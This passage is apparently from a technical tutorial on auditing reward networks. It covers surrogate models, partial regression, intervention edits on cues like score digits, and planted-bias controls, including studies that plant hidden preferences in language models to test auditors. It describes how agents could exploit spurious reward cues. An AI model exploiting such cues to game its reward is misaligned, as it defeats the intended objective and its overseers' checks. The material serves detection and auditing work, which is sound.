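Least squares makes the remainder u uncorrelated with both c and z. Now subtract from every term the part that c predicts. The term a·c vanishes, z becomes v, and u stays the same because c predicts none of it. That leaves

residual = b·v + u.

Since u is also uncorrelated with v, the slope of the residual on v is b. The theorem follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data arose.

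An analyst with a linear surrogate could therefore add the cue to the feature list, refit, and get the same weight. Partial regression is still convenient because the same set of residuals can be used to test any number of suspected features. A plot of the residual against v also shows which transitions the slope depends on.

Adjusting the cue is the essential part. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that if the analyst skips the first move and regresses the raw output on v, the slope stays correct but the standard error does not. If the output of the half-and-half network also has harmless variation of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.050 instead of 0.011, because the raw output contains all the variation due to hits.

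Researchers in other fields have often adjusted the outcome but not the other variable. Xing, Lin and Xing found in *A comparison of approaches to control for confounding factors by regression models* that this widely used shortcut underestimates effects in genetic studies. In accounting research, Chen, Hribar and Melessa found in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* that it can produce false alarms as well as missed effects. A false alarm can arise when the second regression includes two suspects that both accompany hits, but the network uses only one. The naive regression then tends to give the unused one a negative weight.

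Partial regression can also give a false alarm if the surrogate has the wrong form. In the example of the network that rewards hits with an undamaged ship, suppose a light comes on exactly when the ship scores a hit while undamaged. If a weighted sum is used to predict both the network's output and the light, it leaves the same pattern in both residuals, so the partial slope is 1.0 even if the network does not use the light. If a tree is used for both, both residuals are zero, and the analyst can see that the data cannot show whether the network uses the light or the combination of a hit and an undamaged ship. This is why the flexible fit comes first, and why both predictions should use equally flexible models.

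Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, deliberately count the shared part instead. They alter the other features until these no longer predict the audited one, then measure how much accuracy the model loses. This can reveal that a lender's model treats races differently through postcodes even if race is not an input. In the shooting game, however, the method would attribute influence to the digits even in the hits-only network, because hits predict digit changes.

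### How few exceptions limit the test

The standard error of a partial slope is roughly the standard deviation of the unexplained output divided by the square root of the sum of v². That sum is 19.79 in the shooting game, but would be 475 if digit changes were unrelated to hits. Because of this correlation, the 10,000 transitions give only as much information about the digits as roughly 417 uncorrelated transitions would. That is still enough to find the cue worth 0.05 that didn't show up among the largest residuals, since its slope would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero if the harmless variation had a standard deviation of 0.05.

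For surrogates that are not linear, Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, developed a test that works with any regression method. The analyst multiplies the residual e by v for each transition. If the cue adds nothing to the concepts, the products average zero. The test statistic for n transitions is

T = (Σ e·v)² / (Σ e²·v² − (Σ e·v)² / n),

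and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

For the digits-only network, T is about 20.5, a value that would occur by chance about six times in a million. T is close to the number of exceptions because each exception adds about 1 to both sums and the other 9,980 transitions add almost nothing, so T is roughly 20²/20. With three exceptions, T would be about 3, which is not significant, even if the cue explained all three perfectly. The formula is also less reliable with so few exceptions.

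A random set of 1,000 transitions would contain two exceptions on average, and about one such set in seven would contain none. Exceptions from a single episode may share one cause, such as a display glitch, in which case they provide little more evidence than one exception would. Ding shows that standard errors that allow for such clusters are identical in the full and partial regressions. The best remedy is usually to look for situations where the cue and the concept don't occur together, since even thousands more transitions of ordinary play would add only a few exceptions.

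Shah and Peters prove that if the concepts are continuous, a test that guarantees a false-alarm rate of 5% in every possible case will find a real dependence at most 5% of the time. The analyst therefore has to assume something. Shah and Peters' test assumes that both regressions are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. The limit on detection does not apply if the concepts take only a few values, like "hit", because the analyst can then test for the cue separately within each group.

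Even with accurate regressions, the test misses effects that cancel out. Suppose a network gives extra reward near either side of the screen, and the cue is the horizontal distance from the centre, negative on the left. The residual is positive on both sides, while the cue is negative on one and positive on the other, so their products average to zero. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (April 2026), a recent addition to this family of tests, explains that a weighted version of the original test lets the weights depend on the concepts. This helps when a cue raises the reward in some situations and lowers it in others. The projected covariance measure tests for any effect on the average output, including the one at the sides of the screen.

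A test for any dependence between the two sets of residuals can wrongly indicate that the network uses a cue. Shah and Peters show this with an example in which both residuals are large in the same situations but are otherwise unrelated. In a game, this might happen if both vary more on crowded screens.

### Searching the raw input

All these tests need a suspect, unless the analyst trains a second model to predict the residual from the raw input. The projected covariance measure provides a careful way to do this, which Kook and Lundborg (2024), in *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data*, describe for images and other complex data. The analyst splits the data in half. On one half, one model learns to predict the output from the concepts and the raw input together, and another learns to predict it from the concepts alone. The difference between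 their predictions estimates what the raw input adds. (The full method also gives less weight to cases where the output is hard to predict.)

On the other half of the data, the analyst subtracts the part of this difference that the concepts predict, and tests whether the remainder is correlated with the residual. Using the same data for both stages would produce many false alarms. Because the result depends on the random split, Kook and Lundborg average the test statistic over five to ten splits.

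They applied both tests to records of 181,342 patients to see whether race helped predict fluid around the lungs once the chest x-ray, age and sex were known. In samples of 150 to 2,400 patients, only the projected measure detected an effect. The simpler test found it only in the full data, where the correlation between the two sets of residuals was below 0.015. But when they tested whether the x-ray mattered, the simpler test gave the stronger result, so neither test is always better.

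The raw input determines a reward network's output, so finding that it adds information beyond the concepts is unsurprising. Knowing which part of the input holds that information is more useful. An analyst could divide the screen into regions and test each one given the concepts and the other regions. Kook and Lundborg did something similar with three kinds of molecular data from 360 liver cancer patients. Only DNA methylation clearly helped to predict survival once the other two were known.

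This search needs far more data than testing a specific suspected feature. Half of the shooting data contains about ten exceptions, and the second model would have to learn from these that a few digits matter among thousands of pixels. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that there is no cue.

### Many suspects and a shuffled cue

With 20 independent suspected features that the network ignores, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's correction reduces this to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For the digits to be significant at the strictest threshold, 0.05/20, T would have to exceed 9.1, which requires about ten exceptions.

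The analyst should finalize the list of suspected features before seeing the test data. Kook and Lundborg tested ten gene mutations for an effect on how 472 cancer cell lines responded to a drug. Earlier studies had discarded all mutations that were only weakly correlated with the response. After this screening, the projected measure gave p-values below 0.05 for all ten mutations. Without the screening, only two were below 0.05. The second analysis also adjusted for many more mutations, so the screening may not explain the whole difference, but selecting variables by their correlation with the outcome is known to cause false alarms. After Holm's correction, both tests still detected a mutation in the gene the drug was designed to target.

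The analyst can also repeat the analysis a few hundred times with a shuffled cue, which the network cannot be using. The shuffle has to preserve the link between cue and concepts, so in the shooting game the analyst shuffles the digit changes separately within the hits and within the non-hits. The resulting slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.023. Shuffling over all 10,000 transitions at once breaks the link with hits and gives a standard deviation of 0.002, which makes chance slopes look about eleven times too small. The real slope of 1.0 is far larger than chance would produce under either shuffle, but for a weak cue the wrong shuffle could easily produce a false alarm. If a concept is continuous, the analyst can shuffle among transitions with similar values, although this preserves the link only approximately.

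### Residuals checked against known edits

Weon and Kang tested how well residuals isolate an effect they could also measure directly. They used a public reward model and 353 short programming problems, each with a correct and a faulty solution. For every solution, they made a second version that differed only in its comments. Adding comments raised the reward by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for faulty code. As a result, the model scored a correct solution without comments higher than a faulty one with comments only 50.7% of the time.

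They then predicted the reward from formatting features and kept the residual. This reverses the audit so far by removing the suspected cue instead of the legitimate concepts. In the residual, the effect of comments was −0.041 for correct code and 0.035 for faulty code, neither clearly different from zero. The gap between correct and faulty code changed by less than 0.01. The result was this clean partly because comments were equally common in correct and faulty code, so removing their effect removed almost no information about correctness.

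The correction depended on the choice of features. When Weon and Kang used only the length of the code, the effect of the added comments on correct code grew from 0.08 to 0.62. The model rewarded longer explanatory comments but penalised a single bare comment line, and no measure of length can represent both. An auditor who tests length as a suspected feature could miss a dependence on style for the same reason. Even with the full set of features, the correction did not transfer well to three new styles of comment. It overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

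In ordinary data, where quality and surface features are correlated, the subtraction made the score less accurate overall. Weon and Kang measured how often a correct answer to a question about an encyclopedia passage scored above an incorrect one. After the subtraction, this rate rose from 0.706 to 0.882 in the cases that the surface features got wrong, but fell from 0.932 to 0.836 over all cases. They recommend reporting such a residual alongside the original score, never in place of it.

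### Comparing the errors with real outcomes

The residual shows what the network does with a missing feature, but not whether the feature matters for the task. Distill-and-Compare, the method of Tan and colleagues, addresses this by comparing the score with real outcomes. It fits two additive models to the same data with the same features. The mimic model predicts the black-box score, as a surrogate does, and the outcome model predicts what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Each model is a sum of curves, so an analyst can subtract a feature's curve in one model from its curve in the other to see where the score differs from the actual outcomes. The method rescales the score beforehand if it is not proportional to the risk it represents.

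The mimic model of the Chicago police score did not use eight of the 16 available features. The outcome model also used those eight, so they contained information about shootings that the police score left out. For COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for earlier offences but different effects for age, race and gender. For example, the mimic model assigned a low risk to people aged 18 and 19, but they appeared to reoffend at the highest rate of any age. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences, including small groups and missing features, and say that the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

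They therefore added a test for missing features. If the score uses a feature that is absent from the data but helps to predict the outcome, both models lack it and should make larger errors on the same people. The test measures the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, all the intervals were between −0.03 and 0.03, including those for two rank-based measures of correlation.

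A correlation of 0.1 is weak, but it is consistent with the poor fit of every type of model to COMPAS. It could also arise because some people are harder to predict. In Shah and Peters's example of two residuals that are large in the same situations, the sizes have a correlation of 0.39 although no feature is missing. The signed values have a correlation of zero, so it seems safer to keep the signs.

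### Preference labels as outcomes

For a reward network, the natural outcomes are the preference labels. The surrogate serves as the mimic model. The outcome model uses the same concept features and the same type of model, but the analyst fits it to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each pair of clips then gives two errors:

- **Surrogate:** the network's reward for A minus its reward for B, less the same difference according to the surrogate.
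- **Outcome model:** 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, less the predicted probability of choosing A.

If the network puts A ahead by 1.4 and the surrogate puts it ahead by 1.0, the first error is 0.4. If the person chose A and the outcome model gave that choice a probability of 0.7, the second error is 0.3. A positive correlation between the two errors over many pairs suggests that the network and the people both respond to something missing from the list. The pairs should not come from the network's training data, because a network that had memorised accidental choices would produce the same correlation.

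This test always misses a purely spurious cue, because such a cue has no connection with the labels beyond the concepts it accompanies. Tan and colleagues state that the missing feature must both affect the score and predict the outcome. In the shooting game, people choose the clip with more hits, and once the hits are known, the digits don't help predict their choices. The outcome model therefore has no errors that the digits could explain, and the correlation is about zero even though the network's reward depends entirely on the digits.

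Partial regression does not use the labels and gives the digits a slope of 1.0, so the two results are more informative together. If the residual depends on a feature that does not help predict people's choices, the network is probably rewarding something they do not care about. If the feature does help predict them, it could be a real quality that nobody listed, or a bias people share with the network, such as a liking for long answers.

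## Intervene on the cue and reach a verdict

Partial regression needs some transitions in which either the cue or the concept changes without the other. If the score display in the shooting game changed on every hit and at no other time, the part of the cue that hits do not predict would always be zero, and the partial slope would be zero divided by zero. A clean residual would then prove nothing, so the analyst needs inputs in which the cue changes while the concept stays the same.

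### The intervention test

The analyst takes an input x and makes a second version, x′, with a different cue but the same concept features. The surrogate gives both versions the same reward, so any change in the network's output is a change in the residual:

R(x′) − R(x) = e(x′) − e(x).

If the analyst blanks the digits in the shooting game, the digits-only network outputs 0 after every hit, while the surrogate still gives 0.98. The half-and-half network's output drops from 1 to 0.5, and the hits-only network's output stays at 1. Michaud and colleagues similarly removed the score from Seaquest, although they had no surrogate for comparison.

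This test can detect weaker cues than residual analysis. Harmless details, such as the position of a distant enemy, are identical in both versions, so their effects largely cancel in the subtraction. Removing a cue worth 0.05 lowers the output by about 0.05 in each of the 490 hits where the digits changed, so the result no longer depends on 20 exceptions.

Testing with only one kind of edit can still mislead. The five networks below all output 1 when a hit occurs and the digits change, and 0 when neither happens, but they differ when only one of them happens.

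| Network | Hit, digits frozen | No hit, digits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 0 | 1 |
| Half hit, half digits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both required | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Hits only | 1 | 0 |

If a network rewards either a hit or a change in the digits, freezing the digits after a hit will not reveal that it relies on them, because the hit alone is enough for the reward. An agent could still exploit that network by changing the digits without hitting anything, so the analyst has to add the cue where it is absent as well as remove it where it is present. The edits should also cover values that an agent could reach but the recorded data lacks. In Reacher, the weight on joint velocity mattered only at speeds far above those in the training data.

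It helps to write down the expected change before making the edit. If the partial slope is 0.5, the expected drop is 0.5. If the slope is 1.0 but freezing the digits changes nothing, the network probably uses something that accompanies digit changes, such as a flash beside the display. Researchers have often skipped such experiments. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that 11 papers had made about game-playing agents using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

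### Separating the cue from the concept

Suitable inputs are easiest to get from the recorded data. The 20 exceptions in the shooting game are all real screens, but they are few, and two screens that both show a hit usually differ in other ways too.

Editing the input solves both problems, because the analyst can copy the old digits into the later frame and leave everything else unchanged. This is easy for a reward network, which can score any image or pair of images without running the game. For text, the equivalent is a pair of answers that differ in one property.

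The third option is to alter the environment and record new data. Breakout updates its score one step late, and an analyst could make the shooting game do the same. If no two hits came in successive steps, all 500 hits would occur without a digit change, and 500 other transitions would have a digit change without a hit. The old surrogate's fidelity to the digits-only network would fall from 0.958 to about −1.1, worse than predicting the same reward for every transition. Its fidelity to the hits-only network would stay at 1.

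Tools for this exist for Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so the tool overwrites values in the game's memory while the game runs. In Pong, agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle. The LazyEnemy variation reads the ball's horizontal speed and resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The paddle then stands still, so its height no longer reveals where the ball is.

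A drop in performance after such a change could mean that the game has become harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this possibility on about 130 people recruited online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose in 13 of 15 games, fell slightly in one and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. Deep learning agents did much worse in most of the variations. Even the most robust kind lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

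These results concern agents' policies, and some of the losses may come from unfamiliar screens rather than a specific shortcut. The human comparison would still be useful for a reward network. If people judge clips from the original and altered games the same way but the network scores them differently, the network is responding to something people do not care about.

Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the environment can explicitly demonstrate reliance on a shortcut. That seems too strong for reward networks, since Michaud and colleagues used a few hand-made images to identify the rule their maze network followed.

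### When the edit changes too much

An edited image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may change for that reason. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that covering part of an image with a grey square adds new edges and colour. For example, the square might raise a classifier's confidence that the image contains an elephant. They blur a small region instead, which removes detail without adding much.

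Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit by what they change:

- **Distortion** changes the pixels but not the state of the game.
- **A semantics-preserving edit** changes the game's state, and therefore the pixels, but leaves the concepts of interest alone. Mirroring the brick wall in Breakout is an example.
- **A "fat-hand" edit** also changes a concept by accident, as when moving the player to a new position alters its distance from every enemy.

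Blanking the score digits distorts the screen. Changing the score inside the game preserves the concept "hit" and lets the game draw a normal screen. Atrey and colleagues made such changes with Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games whose state researchers can set directly. With either method, it is worth recomputing the concept features after each edit and discarding pairs in which they changed. Otherwise the surrogate's output may change too, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the score.

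The analyst can also make a placebo edit, which is the same kind of change applied to an equally large patch of the screen that should not affect the reward. If the network's output changes just as much, the original result is evidence of the editing method's effect rather than the network's reliance on the digits.

Different edits to the same cue can also have different effects. Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as they highlighted the player. They changed the score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. The table shows how the change in the agent's reward correlated over time with the change in how strongly one kind of saliency map highlighted the score.

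| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

All four changes altered the reward that the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the paper singles out the two irregular ones for poor performance. The saliency maps hardly changed. They had correctly suggested that the score was worth investigating, but they barely tracked what happened when it changed. (The paper's text describes only one of the four correlations as statistically significant, whereas its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three. Successive steps of a game are so similar that these p-values mean little anyway.)

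An auditor who had only frozen the score might have underestimated how much the agent depended on it. For a reward network, it seems sensible to freeze, blank and randomise the score digits, and to trust a conclusion more if all three edits support it.

### Cues that nobody suspected

The analyst can only edit a cue that someone has thought of. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. The tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

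To test whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the planted class, then counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew where to look. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps of spurious hand X-ray models scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. But the maps of normal models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. For the blurred background, the maps of spurious models scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

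Concept scores, which measure how strongly a named concept affects a prediction, are closer to a surrogate's feature list. Adebayo and colleagues detected the tag and the stripes with these scores when they tested for those cues by name. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, they could not distinguish spurious models from normal ones.

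They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, cues unknown | Normal model, cues known | Spurious model, cues unknown | Spurious model, cues known |
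|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat more cautious about the spurious model even when they did not know about the cues. But they rejected it only when they both knew about the cues and saw the concept scores.

The more optimistic result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* depends on a similar kind of advance knowledge. For each planted cue, the researchers trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models that relied on the cue and 70 that did not, then tested it on explanations from 60 other models. With heat maps of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time, even though people could see no obvious sign of the cue in many of the maps. With extracted concepts, it was right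 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could build such a detector only for cues they had already thought to plant.

An auditor can find some suspect cues by blurring one patch of the screen at a time, as Michaud and colleagues did. Greydanus and colleagues moved the blur across screens of 80 by 80 pixels in steps of five, which gives 256 positions per screen. The auditor could keep only the edits that leave the concept features unchanged and list the regions where the output changes most. For the digits-only network, the score display would be near the top of the list. This search would miss cues that have no particular location, such as overall brightness. It could also miss a cue when another cue can produce the same output, as in the network for which either a hit or a digit change is enough. For text, *RewardExplainer* describes recent work in which language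 models repeatedly propose and test possible biases.

### Planting a cue to test the audit

If an audit finds nothing, the analyst needs to know whether it would have found a cue that was there. Greydanus and colleagues tested this for their saliency maps by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These pixels showed the action an expert agent was most likely to choose. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert with these hints. A control group received random values in the same pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself.

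After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Of 31 students who watched a pair of Breakout agents, 35.5% chose the control agent as more robust before seeing the maps and 58.1% did afterwards, an increase of only seven students. About a quarter still chose the agent that read the hints.

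The same design would suit a reward network. The analyst trains one copy on clips with a small square in the corner of the screen that is brighter in preferred clips, and another copy on clips where the square's brightness is random. Networks do not always learn a cue that predicts the labels, so the analyst should edit the square to confirm that the first copy depends on it. A colleague then runs the whole audit on both copies without knowing which is which.

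Another control takes less compute because it needs no training. The analyst adds 0.2 to the network's recorded output whenever the digits change, then checks whether the surrogate and the residual analysis reveal the addition. Repeating this with smaller amounts shows how weak a cue the audit can detect on the available data.

The random copy matters because audits also report cues that do not exist. *Distill to Detect* (2026) planted a hidden preference for owls or the soft drink Fanta in language models and had an automated auditor look for it. In roughly 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, this was its only conclusion. If each session had an independent 25% chance of such a false alarm, the chance of at least one across five sessions would be 76%. The paper therefore counts how many sessions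 find the same preference, instead of raising an alarm whenever a session finds something.

Success with one planted cue may not carry over to another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted race, age and gender biases in models for clinical use and asked an auditing agent to find them. Tools that examine a model's internal workings all helped with race, but one of them, steering, reduced recovery of the age bias by 0.21. A good set of controls would include cues of different kinds and strengths, and more than a few networks. Even if an audit found the cue in all ten of ten networks, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 74% at the usual 5% level.

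### Agreement on outputs and on inputs

The intervention test checks whether the surrogate and the network respond to the same inputs, which ordinary fidelity does not measure. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of agreement separately. Its surrogates were open language models rather than simple concept models, and they stood in for closed language models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect.

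Eleven models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Prediction fidelity was the squared correlation between two models' preferences for "yes" over "no". Attribution fidelity was the correlation between the changes in those preferences from deleting one sentence at a time. The median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When single words were deleted instead, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Across all tests, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

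Much of this gap came from pooling questions with different correct answers. Two models that usually answer correctly will both favour "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on the other, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the gap was much smaller, with medians of 0.498 and 0.428. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was the higher of the two.

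The shooting game shows the same effect in an extreme form. The surrogate's fidelity of 0.958 to the digits-only network comes entirely from the difference between hits and non-hits. The surrogate outputs 0.98 for every hit, so it explains none of the network's variation among hits, and its fidelity there is 0. Its fidelity among non-hits is also 0.

An auditor who measures attribution fidelity should keep track of the sign, which squaring a correlation discards. Suppose the auditor edits ordinary hits in two ways, first freezing the digits and then, separately, removing the hit but keeping the digit change. The digits-only network's output changes by −1 and 0, while the surrogate's changes by 0 and −0.98. The correlation between these changes is −1, so the squared correlation is 1, even though the network responds only to the digits and the surrogate only to the hit. The R-squared formula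 used for fidelity so far gives about −2.9.

### Does the cue change the agent's behaviour?

A reward network can depend on a cue without much affecting the agent it trains. In Michaud and colleagues' second maze, the learned reward was badly wrong but still highest at the goal, so agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Lamparth and colleagues use a formula that helps to explain when a change in reward affects behaviour. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, and training penalises it for departing from its starting policy. The best policy then gives each option y a probability proportional to

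π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the option's probability before training and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding the same amount to the reward of every option changes nothing. A cue that is present whatever the agent does therefore has no effect on its choice, even though removing the cue lowers the network's output.

A cue that favours one option may also have little effect if the agent rarely tries that option. Suppose shooting an enemy earns a reward of 1 and a trick that changes the digits earns 1.5, but the agent initially uses the trick only 0.1% of the time. With β = 1, training raises this to 0.16%. With β = 0.05, which allows much stronger optimisation, training raises it to 96%. A reward network that passes a short training run could therefore still fail a longer one.

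Lamparth and colleagues call a reward correction a "silent non-op" when it changes the reward's outputs but neither improves the true reward nor shifts the agent to another spurious feature. They recommend testing corrections with at least two starting policies of different origins. The test can be a short training run or best-of-N selection, which generates several attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward. An auditor can use this procedure and count, before and after optimisation, how often the digits change without a hit. If the count rises, the cue is causing harm. If it doesn't, the network still has the flaw, and a different agent or one trained more strongly might exploit it.

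### Verdicts

In the table, "fidelity" refers to a surrogate fitted without the suspected cue. There is no universal threshold for "high" fidelity, so the auditor has to set one using the planted controls. "Related" means the partial slope of the residual on the cue is clearly different from zero. "Unrelated" includes cases where the cue never varies independently of the concepts. The output "changes" if edits to the cue have a clear effect and placebo edits do not.

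| Fidelity | Residual and cue | Network's output after the edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unrelated | Unchanged | No evidence that the network uses this cue. The surrogate is a reasonable summary for the inputs tested. |
| High | Unrelated | Changes | Masking. A listed concept is standing in for the cue, so the surrogate's rule is wrong. |
| High | Related | Unchanged | The network probably uses something that accompanies the cue. Look at the exceptions again. |
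| High | Related | Changes | The network uses the cue, and the surrogate hides most of its effect. The slope and the edit should agree in size. |
| Low | Unrelated | Unchanged | The surrogate is missing something else. Try a more flexible model, then more features. |
| Low | Unrelated | Changes | The network uses the cue, but its effects cancel out or the data has too few exceptions. Other features may be missing too. |
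| Low | Related | Unchanged | The surrogate has the wrong form, or an unlisted feature accompanies the cue. |
| Low | Related | Changes | The network uses the cue. Add it to the list, refit the surrogate and examine what remains. |

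## Audit a language reward model

An auditor can take the same steps with a language reward model as with a game, but the reward model's scores can be compared only between answers to the same prompt. The auditor also usually needs another language model to judge whether an answer is helpful or polite, and its judgements contain errors.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Preference training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can give every answer to some prompt a low score without mispredicting any choice. Suppose it scores two answers about a capital city, 10 and 30 words long, at 3.0 and 3.4, and two essays on another topic, 300 and 500 words long, at −1.0 and −0.6. The longer answer scores 0.4 higher in each pair. Across all four answers, however, longer ones tend to score lower, so a surrogate fitted to the pooled scores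 would give length a negative weight.

The usual correction is to give the surrogate a separate constant for each prompt. With two answers per prompt, this is equivalent to predicting the difference in reward from the differences in features. But the constants inflate R-squared. Even if the scores were pure noise, one constant for every two answers would explain about half of the variance, so it is better to compute fidelity on the differences.

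### Concepts measured with error

In the shooting game, a program could record hits directly. When a concept has to be rated instead, errors in the ratings can make a reward model appear to use a cue that it ignores.

Let q be the true quality of an answer and ℓ its length, both scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the reward depends on quality alone, so R = q, and the rater's score is c = q + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.5. Regressing the reward on the rating and the length gives

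R ≈ 0.6·c + 0.2·ℓ.

Length gets a weight of 0.2 because it contains information about quality that is missing from the noisy rating. Partial regression gives the same 0.2, so a clear partial slope is weaker evidence here than it was in the game. Averaging four independent ratings of each answer would reduce this false weight to about 0.07.

Averaging does not help if the rater makes the same mistake every time. A rater that mistakes long answers for helpful ones will produce a "helpfulness" score that partly measures length. The surrogate can then mask a real length bias by attributing it to helpfulness.

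Length, format and tone therefore belong on the feature list from the start. The auditor should count whatever can be counted, though tone usually still needs a rater. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, use five features that can be computed by counting: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and the share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt.

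### A regression on intended and unintended features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, fitted a linear surrogate of this kind to an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used 160,800 pairs of dialogues from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which people had chosen the better of two replies. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue yes or no on 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and 17 were features that training might have instilled by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The surrogate was

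r(t) = α + Σ β_f·t_f + ε,

where α is the constant for the prompt, t_f is 1 if text t has feature f and 0 otherwise, and β_f is the number of points that the feature adds.

They fitted the surrogate to two versions of the reward model, one trained only on other preference data and one also trained on the Anthropic pairs. The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, about a seventh of the later model's range of scores. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So training on the Anthropic pairs shifted the model towards an intended feature, but the model still gave extra reward to eloquent text.

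The regression is a weighted sum, so it cannot express that refusing a dangerous request is good and refusing a harmless one is bad. Its single weight on refusal averages the two. The remainder ε may contain both unlisted cues and what Spangher and colleagues call the tacit part of preference, which programs cannot check and rubrics cannot express. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to find unintended features and that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

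They also removed any feature that the other features predicted with an R-squared above 0.8. This is standard practice because the weights of such features are unstable. In an audit, though, this rule discards the features most likely to stand in for one another. In the shooting game, it would have removed hits, digit changes or both.

The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. In 73% of the pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels did not favor either text, so the weights on those features depend mainly on the other 27%.

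The later reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked as people did, but only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the opposite way. The human labels may be noisy, and Revel and colleagues found many pairs hard to tell apart by hand. But the result could also come from a bias that GPT-4 Turbo shares with the reward model, in which case one language model's ratings would be a poor check on another.

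They also had a small language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs in a different tone. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. Making the chosen text less positive, or the rejected text more positive, raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12% to 13%. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, even though eloquence had a weight of 0.81 in the regression. This is a reason not to treat the regression weight as proof of an effect, but the test covered only 1% of the data and could easily have missed one.

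### Surrogates built from internal features

An auditor could avoid incomplete lists and noisy ratings by taking the features from inside the reward model. Researchers extract such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

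r = Σ w_i·z_i,

where z_i is how strongly feature i is active and w_i is its weight. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter language model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, so this design need not cost accuracy. Like a tree trained directly on preferences, the sum is the reward itself, so there is no residual and the weights are the real ones.

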